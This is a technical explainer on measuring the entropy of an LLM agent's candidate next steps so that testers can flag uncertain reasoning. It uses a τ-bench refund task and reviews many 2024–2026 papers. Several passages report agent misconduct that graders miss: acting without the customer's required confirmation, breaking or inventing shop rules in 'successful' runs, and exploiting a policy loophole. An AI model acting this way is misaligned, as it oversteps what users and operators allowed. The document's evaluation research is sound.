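# Using the entropy of candidate next steps to flag uncertain reasoning in LLM agents

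## What an agent's step is and what entropy says about it

A large language model (LLM) writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks one. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop, where it reasons about a task, acts through a tool such as a database query, reads the result and reasons again. Because each token is picked from a set of probabilities, most runs could have gone differently at many points. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the options. A tester can compute it at each point in a run, flag the steps with high values as ones where the model was unsure, and read those first.

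### One refund, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test for customer-service agents. In one task, a language model plays a customer, Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop accepts only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she has to choose, she will take whichever saves her more, and she wants to know how much each option would save.

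In a good run the agent finds her account by name and postcode, looks up the order, and works out that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. It tells her both amounts, waits for a yes, and calls the return tool. The shop's rules require both the identity check and the explicit yes, and *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reprints the full policy. A step is one turn of the loop, made up of a piece of reasoning and the action it leads to. The full sequence of steps and results is the trajectory. A reasoning node is a step seen as a point where the agent could have continued in several ways. Those possible continuations (return the bottle, exchange the furniture, ask a question) are the candidate next steps. In work without tools, a step is one segment of a chain of reasoning.

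*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) models the loop with probabilities. The agent draws an action from a distribution that depends on the state so far (the conversation log and the database) and on the latest observation. The customer or the tool then returns a new observation, drawn from its own distribution, and the state updates. Each turn therefore has two random draws, and the agent makes only the first. This randomness can have a large effect on results. When Yao and colleagues ran gpt-4o, a leading model of 2024, it solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but the chance of solving the same task in all eight attempts was only about 25%. Some of that variation came from the simulated customer, which is also a model that samples its replies.

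At the end of a run, the grader in *τ-bench* compares the final database with the one correct database and checks that the agent's messages contain the two figures. If the agent returns the bottle without waiting for Mei's yes, the database comes out the same and the run still passes, a gap that Yao and colleagues themselves point out. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) estimated that between 27% and 78% of reported successes, across three models and two domains, involved a violation such as breaking a shop rule or inventing one. The judge was itself a language model, GPT-5, so the exact shares should be treated with some caution, but even the low end means that a pass does not guarantee that the agent's steps were sound.

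A failing grade can also mislead. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking task that the model Opus 4.5 "failed" because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off than the expected solution would have.

Even when the failure is real, the final result doesn't show which step caused it. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), an agent fetches a table of film rankings at step 12 and compares two of them incorrectly at step 16, but the error becomes visible only at step 19, when the agent gives the resulting count. Tracing a failed run back to the step that caused the failure is called failure attribution. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that a trajectory may have dozens or even hundreds of steps, and that tracing it by hand is expensive and inconsistent.

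Asking another model to find the step where a run went wrong helps only partly. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave transcripts of failed runs to five recent closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. The models named the right step in 43–52% of short runs, which average 9 steps, and in 25–39% of long ones, which average 29. The percentages for long runs are all consistent with a sample of only 28, so the ranking of the models means little. Entropy, by contrast, is computed from the agent's own probabilities at each step, so nobody has to understand the transcript.

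### Shannon entropy

For a set of options with probabilities p, the Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over all the options. The quantity −log p is the surprisal of an option: it is zero for a certainty and grows as the option becomes less likely. Entropy is therefore the average surprisal. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, with logarithms to base 2 it is the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

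Suppose the agent must choose between returning the bottle and exchanging the furniture, and gives each a probability of 0.5. The entropy is then H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = 0.693 nats, or exactly 1 bit, the maximum for two options. If the split is 0.9 to 0.1, H = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325 nats, or 0.469 bits. If one option has all the probability, H is zero.

The maximum entropy increases with the number of options, since k equally likely options give ln k nats. For a more readable figure, *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) uses exp(H), with H in nats, as the effective number of remaining options. This number is 2 for the fair choice and about 1.4 for the lopsided one.

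Papers report entropy in different units, so the units need checking before a value is reused. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) use nats in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, whereas *Don't Blink* (2026) uses bits, calculated from only the 20 most probable tokens. For a two-way choice, a cut-off of 0.5 corresponds to a split of about 80 to 20 in nats and about 89 to 11 in bits.

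Entropy also doesn't depend on which option holds the probability. A 90% to 10% split has an entropy of 0.325 nats whether it favors the return or the exchange, though only the return is right for Mei. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* describes a chain of reasoning in which the answer 12 leads at first and then loses its support to 18. Entropy can be the same before and after such a switch.

### Three distributions that share a name

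"Predictive entropy" means the Shannon entropy of a model's output distribution, and different authors have different outputs in mind.

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs* (Arteaga, Schön and Pielawski, 2024) uses the phrase for token entropy, which is the entropy of the distribution over the next token. Token entropy has one value for every token position, so a single agent step may contain hundreds of values.

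Candidate entropy is the entropy over the candidate next steps at one node. It treats "return the bottle" as one option however the agent words it, so someone must first decide which pieces of text count as the same step. There are several ways to build this set of candidates. Deciding which steps are the same is harder for actions than for sentences. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that two sentences are equivalent if they mean the same, but whether two actions are equivalent also depends on their consequences in the task. For example, the return tool in *τ-bench* takes a payment method as an input. Two calls that differ only in payment method are nearly identical as text but send Mei's money to different places.

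Answer entropy is the entropy over possible final answers, given the reasoning so far. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* calls it predictive answer entropy. It averages over every way the reasoning might continue, so people usually estimate it by sampling several continuations to the end and counting the answers. For Mei's agent, the "answer" would be the final outcome: bottle returned, furniture exchanged, or nothing done.

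*ETR* (2026) splits a chain of reasoning into steps and assigns each an entropy, which it describes as the uncertainty at that step. This number is the entropy of the next token after the step ends. It may well be useful, but it measures uncertainty about only one token. A reader could easily mistake it for uncertainty about the next step or the answer, and so misread the results.

At one and the same point in a run the three can differ widely, for a few separate reasons.

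One cause of high token entropy is that the same answer can be worded in several ways. Lin and colleagues note that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are a single answer, but a model that spreads its probability across them has high token entropy. Semantic entropy is designed to remove this effect by grouping sampled outputs by meaning before counting them. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of choosing between "company" and "company's", where token entropy is high but the choice doesn't affect the reasoning.

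Entropy also depends on where in the step it is measured. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) finds that most tokens in a chain of reasoning have low entropy and that a minority with high entropy act as forks. An agent that is equally likely to choose a return or an exchange may still write "Let me look at the options" with near certainty, because entropy rises only at the token where the two continuations diverge, and it can fall again right after. Arteaga and colleagues saw uncertainty rise when a model met a question it could not answer from the given text, then fall sharply once the model had written the first invented token. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) tracks the distribution over outcomes token by token and finds that it may change abruptly at a single token.

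Candidate entropy doesn't show whether the choice of step affects the answer. Suppose the agent is equally likely to look up the order first or to reread the returns policy first, and that either way it ends with the return in 98 runs out of 100 and with the exchange in the other two. Its candidate entropy is 0.69 nats and its answer entropy is about 0.10. If the agent is instead sure to look up the order, but the answer depends on the result, candidate entropy is near zero and answer entropy stays high until the database replies.

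Oh and colleagues also consider the joint uncertainty of the entire trajectory. By the chain rule for entropy, this total equals the uncertainty of the initial request plus, for each turn, the uncertainty of the action and of the observation that follows. The total may help predict whether a run will fail, but finding the bad step requires the separate terms for the actions.

### Two meanings of "testing"

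Developers can test an agent before release with an evaluation run, in which the agent attempts a prepared task and a grader scores the attempt. According to Anthropic, developers can run automated evaluations of this kind without real users.

In machine learning, "test time" or "inference time" means any use of a model after training, whether or not the model is being evaluated. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe is using it at test time.

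Marking uncertain steps for a tester is part of evaluation, but many of the methods come from work on test time, where entropy is used to steer a run in progress. For example, a chain of reasoning can be ended once its entropy drops below a set value. A live agent has to decide at once whether to act, ask or stop, without being told the right answer. Oh and colleagues consider methods that compare many sampled responses infeasible in long interactions because they require too much computation. A tester, however, can restore a saved state of the test environment, sample twenty continuations from one node overnight, and check the flagged steps against a known correct outcome. Oh and colleagues also point out that most leading models do not consistently give users access to their output probabilities, which is an obstacle in both settings.

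### Missing knowledge and several good answers

An agent's uncertainty is epistemic when it lacks a fact, and more data or computation can in principle reduce it. For example, Mei's agent may not know that the shop allows only one return or exchange per order, which it could learn by reading the policy. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when the request itself has several possible readings, or when several continuations are equally good. If a customer who has bought two bottles writes "I want to return the bottle", knowing more about the shop won't help the agent work out which one the customer means.

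Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty call for different responses. Lin and colleagues recommend looking things up or deferring to someone else when the uncertainty is epistemic, and asking the user when the request is ambiguous. They also give an exact relation between the two kinds. If many versions of a model are all compatible with the same training data, the entropy of their averaged prediction equals the average of their individual entropies (the aleatoric part) plus a term for how much the versions disagree (the epistemic part).

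If one of two versions is certain of the return and the other is certain of the exchange, their average is an even split with an entropy of 0.693 nats, all of which comes from disagreement between them. If each version is evenly split by itself, the average has the same entropy, but none of it comes from disagreement.

A tester normally has only one version of a model, so the disagreement term is always zero and the formula attributes all the uncertainty to the task, even when it comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. Arteaga and colleagues avoid this by training a small ensemble, with four versions in most of their experiments, but most testers cannot do that with someone else's model. High entropy at a step therefore does not by itself show whether the agent was missing something or had two good ways to continue. Tools make these cases harder to distinguish. When a database returns stale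 or contradictory results, it adds noise that the agent did not cause but can sometimes reduce by querying again.

### Two yardsticks: AUROC and calibration

Studies of whether entropy finds errors mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong item gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. If a run has one wrong step with an entropy of 0.5 and four right steps with entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the wrong step scores higher than three of the four right steps, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same whether entropy is in nats or bits.

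An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 80% confidence to each of fifty steps, about forty should be correct. Entropy is not a probability of being correct, so it has to be converted into one before its calibration can be measured. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee a useful ranking of steps. An agent that gets 70% of its steps right and reports 70% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, and a tester can't use its confidence to decide which steps to check first.

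Calibrated confidence in each step does not guarantee that multiplying those confidences gives a calibrated confidence for the whole run. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an agent takes two steps that both succeed if a coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. A confidence of one half is correct for each step, and the product is a quarter, but the run succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, one half is still correct for each step and the product is still a quarter, but the run never succeeds.

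## Entropy over a set of candidate next steps

To compute candidate entropy at a node, a tester needs a list of the distinct steps the agent could take there and a probability for each. For K candidates, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

with a maximum of ln K. Dividing by ln K therefore puts every node on a scale from 0 to 1:

H_norm = H / ln K.

Suppose Mei's agent has worked out both savings and is choosing its next step. It could call the return tool, ask Mei to confirm, call the exchange tool, or transfer her to a human, and it gives these steps probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. The entropy is 1.11 nats out of a maximum of 1.39, or 0.80 after normalization. If one step had a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy would be only 0.17 nats, or 0.12 after normalization.

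If the list counts "I'll process the return now" and "Let me return the bottle for you" as separate steps, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25, the entropy rises from 1.11 to 1.49 nats, even though the decision hasn't changed. The extra 0.38 nats is the entropy of the choice between the two wordings (0.69 nats) multiplied by the 0.55 probability that the agent chooses the return.

Normalized entropy also depends on which steps the tester lists. An even choice between two steps has a normalized entropy of 1. Adding two absurd steps with almost no probability lowers it to about 0.5, because ln K doubles while H barely changes. Leaving out a step can raise the value. Without the transfer to a human, the entropy for Mei's agent falls to 0.96 nats, but its normalized entropy rises to 0.87. Normalized values are therefore comparable only when the tester builds every list in the same way. If a node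 has only one possible step, ln K is zero and normalized entropy is undefined.

Most of the difficulty is in getting the list of candidate steps and their probabilities. The model can write out the options and pick one, a program can score a set of permitted actions, or the tester can sample the step many times and record the results.

### Listing options and picking a letter

The most direct way to score a step is to multiply the probabilities of its tokens, but this penalizes long steps. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a step of 5 tokens scores 0.59 and a step of 15 tokens scores 0.21. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that avoids this length bias, for robots that take instructions in ordinary language.

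In one KnowNo example, a person tells a robot to place "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. KnowNo first shows the model a few worked examples and asks it to write four different next steps, labeled A to D. A program then adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model has to pick one of the five by answering with a single letter. Each step is therefore represented by one token, whatever its length, and the probabilities of the five letters, rescaled to sum to one, serve as scores for whole steps.

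Ren and colleagues used these scores with conformal prediction, a calibration method, to decide when the robot should ask for help. They present the multiple-choice format as an efficient way to divide the model's possible outputs into groups with different meanings. They did not compute an entropy from the scores, but the entropy of the five letter probabilities is an entropy over candidate next steps.

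The fifth option stands for every step the model failed to list, so its probability needs a separate check. Suppose it gets a probability of 0.90 and the four listed steps get 0.03, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02. The entropy is 0.46 nats, or 0.29 normalized, which suggests fairly high confidence even though the model gave little probability to any step it listed. A tester who looks only at the entropy would miss this node.

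To test whether the letters helped, Ren and colleagues compared them with ordinary text probabilities in simulated tasks with blocks and bowls. The target success rate was 85% throughout, so better scores should mean the robot needs help less often. In tasks with vague numbers ("a few blocks"), where the options varied most in length, the robot asked for help in 79% of trials with letters and 100% with text probabilities. When the options were similar in length, it asked in 18% of trials with letters and 32% with text probabilities.

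Length is probably not the whole explanation. Ren and colleagues also tried perplexity, which averages over tokens and so corrects for length, but the robot still asked for help in 100% and 36% of trials. They suggest that the multiple-choice format itself makes the model's confidence more accurate.

However, labeling the options with letters introduces its own bias. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, it favored options D and E over A and B. A tester can reduce this bias by shuffling the options and averaging over several orders, which requires a few extra calls.

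If the agent can take only a limited number of actions, the tester can supply the list instead of asking the model for one. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) gave each robot in a team a multiple-choice question listing its skills, so the model could choose only valid actions. This works for one decision at a time but not for joint decisions, because three robots with ten choices each have 1,000 joint options. When the model was asked for a short list of joint options instead, it struggled to write valid ones as teams grew and often chose "other option, not listed". Wang and colleagues therefore had the robots choose one after another, and each model was given the choices already made.

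A tester can split up a tool call with several arguments in the same way. By the chain rule, the entropy of the whole call is the entropy of the tool choice plus the average entropy of the arguments given the tool. For Mei's agent, the tester could first ask which tool to call and then, for the return tool, which payment method to use.

Letter probabilities measure what the model picks when it sees the options side by side, but in a real run the agent writes its step without a menu. This matters most for agents that reason before they act, where the result also depends on whether the tester asks before or after the reasoning. Suppose half of the agent's possible chains of reasoning lead to the return and half to the exchange, and each one ends in certainty. If the tester asks after the reasoning, the entropy is zero in every run, although it is 0.69 nats over the step as a whole. Asking before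 the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because the letter probabilities then reflect the model's first impression, which the reasoning may overturn.

### Scoring the permitted actions

*ComfySearch* (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2026) computes candidate entropy without a multiple-choice question. Its agent builds workflows in ComfyUI, a program for connecting components into a pipeline that generates images or video. Each action makes one small edit, such as adding a component or connecting two, and a validator rejects edits that would break the workflow.

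At each step, Su and colleagues take a restricted set of candidates, such as the K most probable actions that the format allows, and apply the normalized entropy formula to their probabilities. For the result to be a true entropy, the K probabilities must first be rescaled to sum to one, a step their formula leaves implicit.

This avoids a second prompt, but length bias returns if each action is a string of text, because its probability is again a product over tokens. Rescaling can also hide an agent's preference for a forbidden action. Suppose Mei's agent assigns a probability of 0.80 to processing both the return and the exchange, which the shop forbids, 0.15 to the return alone and 0.05 to the exchange alone. A program that scores only permitted actions drops the first option and rescales the others to 0.75 and 0.25. The entropy is then 0.56 nats, which suggests moderate doubt between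 two acceptable steps. Recording how much probability fell outside the permitted set would reveal the preference for the forbidden action.

ComfySearch uses the entropy to decide where to explore a second continuation. It calculates ΔH, the change in normalized entropy since the previous step, and puts α + βΔH through a logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It starts a new branch when the result is above 0.5. Su and colleagues report α = 0.5 and β = 0.2. Since ΔH lies between −1 and 1, the result is always between 0.57 and 0.67, so the rule as printed would start a branch at every step.

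ComfySearch met all the requirements in 71.5% of the 200 tasks in its main benchmark, compared with 64% for the best earlier system. But it also validates and repairs each edit and had task-specific training, so its success is not evidence that entropy identified the right steps.

### Sampling the step and merging

A tester can also restore the saved state at a node, sample the agent's next step k times without executing it, and group equivalent samples. A group containing n of the k samples has an estimated probability of n/k. The entropy over the groups is a semantic entropy. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) credits the method to Kuhn and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023 for question answering.

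The usual grouping tool is an entailment model, a smaller language model that estimates whether one sentence follows from another. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) puts two samples in the same group if each entails the other with a probability above 0.5. In an example from Ren and colleagues, two plans for putting a sponge away differ only in whether they mention opening the drawer first or last, and they would normally pass this test. "Refund the bottle to her gift card" and "refund the bottle" should fail it, because the second doesn't imply the first.

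If five samples contain three returns, one exchange and one question to Mei, the entropy is 0.95 nats. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* normalizes by the logarithm of the number of samples, which gives 0.95 / ln 5 = 0.59. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of groups would give 0.86, so two papers can report quite different normalized values for identical samples.

Each group's probability can also be calculated from the model's probabilities instead of from counts. *CoE* (2026) gives each sample a weight based on the probability of its text, corrected for length, and adds up the weights in each group to get the group's probability. This method uses more of the available information, but it requires token probabilities, whereas counting requires only the text.

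Grouping is the weak point of both versions. *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which implements both, cautions that the threshold and the choice of entailment model can significantly affect the results. Grouping also assumes that if one sample matches a second and the second matches a third, then the first matches the third. A similarity threshold doesn't guarantee this, so the groups can depend on the order in which a program compares the samples.

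The samples also have to come from the same point in the task. Running the whole task ten times is easier than restoring a saved state, but the runs soon diverge and may be in different situations by step 6. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) therefore includes a measure that compares only the first action, where all runs still share the same prompt. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) records the earliest step at which the runs take different actions. *GraphACM* (2026) maps ten runs onto a graph of states and checks whether runs that pass through the same state take the same action next.

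### When are two actions the same step?

An entailment model is a reasonable way to test whether two sentences mean the same thing, but often not whether two actions are equivalent. Lin and colleagues point out that two different SQL queries (database requests) may return the same result, while two identical calls may return different results if the environment changes between them. Whether two clicks in a web browser are equivalent depends on the agent's goal. They conclude that semantic entropy over actions needs a task-specific rule for which actions count as equivalent.

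*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) tries two rules for merging tool calls on sets of ten sampled calls. The strict rule merges calls only if they match exactly. The looser one parses each call and ignores the order of its named arguments. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* uses a still looser rule for its first-action measure, comparing only the type of action, such as which tool the agent calls.

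The choice can change the entropy by more than a factor of two. Suppose ten samples from Mei's agent contain these calls:

- four returns of the bottle, refunded to her credit card
- two more of the same, with the arguments in a different order
- two returns of the bottle, refunded to a gift card
- two exchanges of the furniture

Exact matching gives four groups and an entropy of 1.33 nats. Ignoring argument order gives three groups and 0.95 nats, and matching only by tool name gives two groups and 0.50 nats. Here, 0.95 nats is the right value because the payment method matters and the order of the arguments doesn't.

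Another approach compares what the actions would do. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) asks the model to predict how much time the task will still need after each candidate action, and treats a wide spread of predictions as a sign of inconsistency. No one has to write a rule for which actions in the task count as equivalent, but a single number captures little about an outcome. Mei's agent can finish with a single call whether it chooses the return or the exchange, so the predicted times would agree even though the agent is unsure which to choose.

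In a test environment, a stronger option is to run each sampled call on its own copy of the database and merge the calls that return the same result and leave the same records. This solves the SQL problem and keeps the two payment methods separate. It doesn't work for messages to the customer, which change no records and still have to be compared by meaning.

### GRUET: a graph of sampled reasoning

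*GRUET* (Liang, Hu and Zhang, 2026) combines the two kinds of merging in a study of agents that write code. At each turn, it takes the reasoning and action that the agent produced and samples 14 more by default from the same history. It prompts the agent to number its reasoning steps so that a program can separate them. Each reasoning step and action becomes a node in a graph, with an arrow from each step to the next.

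Reasoning nodes merge if an entailment model classifies each as following from the other. Action nodes mostly contain commands and code, so they merge if their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content) are similar enough. Most samples merge into a narrow path when the agent is sure what to do, but they spread across many branches when it isn't.

GRUET computes a score from this graph by passing uncertainty values along the arrows to a single end node, so the score is not a plain entropy. Each node's value is derived from its token probabilities and shrinks to a tenth at each arrow, so a node three arrows from the end contributes only a thousandth of its value along each path. In practice, the score should depend mainly on how many different actions the samples end in and on the reasoning just before them. The score for the run is the average over all turns.

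Liang and colleagues tested nine models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families on five coding benchmarks. They left out model-benchmark pairs where the model solved nothing or nearly everything, since these leave little to rank. GRUET's average AUROC was 0.75. Semantic entropy, the best of the ten existing methods they tried, reached 0.58 when averaged over turns in the same way.

Those figures are for whole runs, so they don't show that the agent went wrong at the highest-scoring turn in a failed run. GRUET also changes the merging, the use of token probabilities and the scoring formula together, so the comparison with semantic entropy doesn't show which change helped.

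Liang and colleagues describe all ten existing methods as generally near random, which slightly understates the performance of semantic entropy. They require a method to beat random scores by three standard deviations on each of three measures. Semantic entropy does so on AUROC, narrowly falls short on the second measure and clearly falls short on the third.

The similarity threshold for merging actions mattered a good deal for the Qwen3.5 models on three of the five benchmarks, but hardly at all for Gemma 4. Liang and colleagues recommend 0.7 for Qwen3.5 and 0.94 for Gemma 4, so a threshold that suits one agent may not suit another. They based these recommendations on performance across the same benchmarks, which may make the reported results slightly optimistic.

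They also recommend a version that uses less compute by sampling only at the first turn of a run. Its average AUROC is 0.66, but results vary widely between benchmarks. For the Qwen3.5 models on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, first-turn scores had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing. Sampling at every turn raised it to 0.68.

### Errors from sampling

Estimating entropy from samples introduces an error that using letter probabilities does not. Five samples can fall into at most five groups, so their entropy cannot exceed ln 5 = 1.61 nats, however many next steps are possible. *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026) gives the same limit for N sampled answers as log₂ N bits.

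Small samples also miss options. A step with a probability of 0.2 is absent from all five samples 33% of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), from all ten 11% of the time, and from all twenty about 1% of the time. Twenty samples would miss a rarer step, such as the 5% chance that Mei's agent transfers her to a human, 36% of the time. Ren and colleagues had this problem when they asked the model the multiple-choice question with 20 randomized prompts and counted the letters. In some scenarios the model never picked the correct option, so that option got a probability of zero.

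As a result, entropy estimated from simple counts is too low on average. The true value for Mei's agent is 1.11 nats, but the average estimate would be 0.79 from five samples and 0.94 from ten, assuming perfect merging. About one time in twenty, all five samples would agree and the estimate would be zero. This underestimate partly offsets the overestimate from poor merging, but a tester can't assume the two will cancel out.

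*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) corrects for the missing groups with a method ecologists use to account for unseen species. Groups that appear only once suggest that others remain unseen. The Good-Turing estimate of coverage, the total probability of the groups already seen, is 1 − f₁/n, where n is the number of samples and f₁ is the number of groups that appear only once. Dividing the number of observed groups by this coverage gives the estimated total number of groups.

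If the five samples are three returns, one exchange and one question, two of the three groups have a single member. The coverage is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, and the estimated number of groups is 3/0.6 = 5, which is above the true number, four. If all five samples are different, the coverage is zero and the formula divides by zero. The paper instead proposes a hybrid estimate of the number of groups and uses it to adjust the entropy.

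*GraphACM* avoids much of the bias by measuring agreement, the chance that two independent samples take the same action. This chance is Σ p², or 0.39 for Mei's agent, and the share of matching pairs in a sample estimates it without bias, even from a few samples. Its negative logarithm is the Rényi entropy of order two, which gives rare options less weight than Shannon entropy does. This difference matters little for finding steps where an agent's samples are split between two or three main options.

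The sampling temperature also affects the estimate. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the model's probabilities before it picks a token, temperatures above 1 flatten them, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. If Mei's agent made its choice in a single token, lowering the temperature to 0.6 would reduce the entropy from 1.11 to 0.82 nats, and at 0.1 the return would have a probability above 0.999. Liang and colleagues found that GRUET worked less well at a temperature of 0.1, as one would expect if nearly all samples are the same. They also found that results improved quickly between 3 and 10 samples per turn and leveled off between 10 and 15.

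To see how an agent behaves in use, testers should sample its next steps at the temperature it will run at. At a very low temperature, though, the agent may take the same step every time even when it gives a second step almost as much probability. Sampling at temperature 1 can reveal that uncertainty.

### Cost and model access

The methods differ most in what they cost and in how much of the model a tester needs to see.

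| Method | Extra work at each node | Access to the model | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| List options, pick a letter | One short list and one more token | Probabilities of the letters | Missing options; preference for certain letters |
| Score the top K permitted actions | Up to K actions to score | Probabilities of the actions, and control over which are allowed | Length bias; no trace of probability outside the set |
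| Sample, merge and count | k complete steps, plus comparisons | Text only | Missed options; wrong merges |

The differences add up over a long run. The SWE-bench runs that Liang and colleagues recorded took around forty turns. At that length, the letter method needs about 80 short calls, and GRUET with its default of 14 extra samples needs 560 complete turns of reasoning. Comparing the samples takes additional compute. Ten samples form 45 pairs, and an entailment model may have to check each pair in both directions, though its calls take much less compute than the agent's.

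The choice of method often depends on access to the model. For a closed model that returns only text, counting is the only method in the table that works without changes. A tester can still use multiple choice with such a model by asking the question repeatedly and counting the letters. Ren and colleagues did this with 20 prompts and found that it could perform well, though it takes 20 times as much computation at inference and may miss the correct option altogether.

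A tester with access to the model's probabilities can combine sampling and multiple choice. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* describes a method called Self-Assessment, which samples the model's outputs, groups them, presents the groups as options in a multiple-choice question, and reads the probability of each choice. The options come from the model's own outputs, and the probabilities are not limited to multiples of one over the number of samples. The list will still omit any step that never appeared in the samples, so it makes sense to add KnowNo's "an option not listed here".

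## Entropy from the tokens of a single generated step

Multiple-choice questions and repeated sampling both need extra calls to the model. Most studies instead let the agent write its step once, record the model's probability distribution over the vocabulary at every token, and reduce those distributions to one number. This needs no extra generation because the model computes the distributions anyway.

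Token entropy measures how evenly the model spread its probability over tokens along the one path it generated. The drawback is that it doesn't compare candidate next steps or show what would have followed a different token.

### Mean, maximum, perplexity and sequence probability

Suppose a step has T tokens, y₁ to y_T, and the model gives token v a probability of pₜ(v) at position t. The token entropy at that position is

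Hₜ = −Σ pₜ(v) ln pₜ(v),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Four summaries of a step are common.

| Score | Formula | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | (1/T) Σ Hₜ | Average of entropies |
| Maximum token entropy | max Hₜ | Largest single entropy |
| Sequence probability | P = Π pₜ(yₜ) | Not an entropy |
| Perplexity | exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pₜ(yₜ)) = P^(−1/T) | Not an entropy |

Sequence probability and perplexity are related to entropy but differ from it, because they use only the probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote. Both can be computed from the surprisal (negative log probability) of those tokens. If the agent samples from pₜ, the surprisal of the token it writes equals Hₜ on average, but the two can differ greatly in a single step.

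Suppose Mei's agent gives the return tool a probability of 0.90, the exchange and transfer tools 0.05 each, and every other token in the call a probability of 1. The entropy at the tool name is 0.39 nats whichever tool the agent picks, but the sequence probability is 0.90 if it picks the return and 0.05 if it picks the exchange. A tester may well want both measures, because entropy shows where the choice was open, while a low sequence probability can also show that the sampler picked a tool the model had given a low probability.

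The sum of the token entropies, not divided by T, is easier to interpret than their mean or maximum. By the chain rule, its average over many samples of the step estimates the entropy over all the texts the agent could have written for that step. The mean divides the sum by the length and the maximum keeps only one term, so neither estimates this entropy. Two wordings of the same action still count as different outcomes.

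In practice the scores often rank steps similarly. In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens*, Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025) scored the steps of three small models on three sets of maths problems. A separate model, trained to judge reasoning steps, labelled each step right or wrong. For all nine combinations of model and problem set, the AUROCs of entropy, perplexity and a score based on the highest token probability were within about three points of each other.

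### How syntax dilutes the mean

Tool calls are a harder case than maths, because most of their tokens are predictable. Suppose the agent writes a call of 20 tokens. At one of them it is evenly split between the return, exchange and transfer tools, which gives an entropy of ln 3 = 1.10 nats. The other 19 are brackets, quotation marks, field names and digits copied from the order, with an entropy of 0.01 nats each. The mean is then

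(1.10 + 19 × 0.01) / 20 = 0.06 nats,

while the maximum is 1.10. A 20-token sentence with slight doubt about wording throughout, at 0.10 nats per token, has a mean of 0.10 and would rank above the call. Extra syntax makes this worse. With 60 tokens instead of 20, the mean for the same choice of tool falls to 0.03.

Perplexity is also an average, so it is diluted in the same way. It is about 1.06 for the 20-token call, where 1 means complete certainty. The sequence probability is about 0.33, which reflects the three-way choice, but it has the length bias that KnowNo was designed to avoid.

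The maximum token entropy avoids dilution but depends on a single token. An even split between "I'll" and "Let me" gives the same entropy as an even split between two tools. Longer steps contain more of these wording choices, so in several hundred tokens of reasoning, the maximum may well come from one of them.

One response is to combine the scores. In *Entropy-Guided Loop*, a small company study of single answers, Correa and de Matos (2025) had a model revise its answer if the perplexity, the maximum token entropy or the number of low-probability tokens was high. When perplexity was the only trigger, answer quality, as judged by human raters, fell from 94.7% to 87.3% of a larger reasoning model's. But the model also revised fewer answers (18% instead of 31%), so part of the loss may come from fewer revisions rather than a poorer choice of which answers to revise.

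### Choosing which tokens to count

A tester can also average over selected parts of the step, instead of averaging over all its tokens or keeping just one. *GUT* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this as part of a method that, like GRUET, merges sampled chains of reasoning into a graph. It computes a score for each token (entropy or one of three alternatives) and averages the scores over a sliding window of neighboring tokens. It then keeps only the highest-scoring, first or last few percent of the windows.

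With windows of five tokens, the 20-token call has 16 windows. Those that contain the choice of tool average (1.10 + 4 × 0.01) / 5 = 0.23 nats, so keeping only the top 10% of windows gives a score of 0.23 instead of 0.06. A single uncertain choice of wording still raises this score, but less than it raises the maximum.

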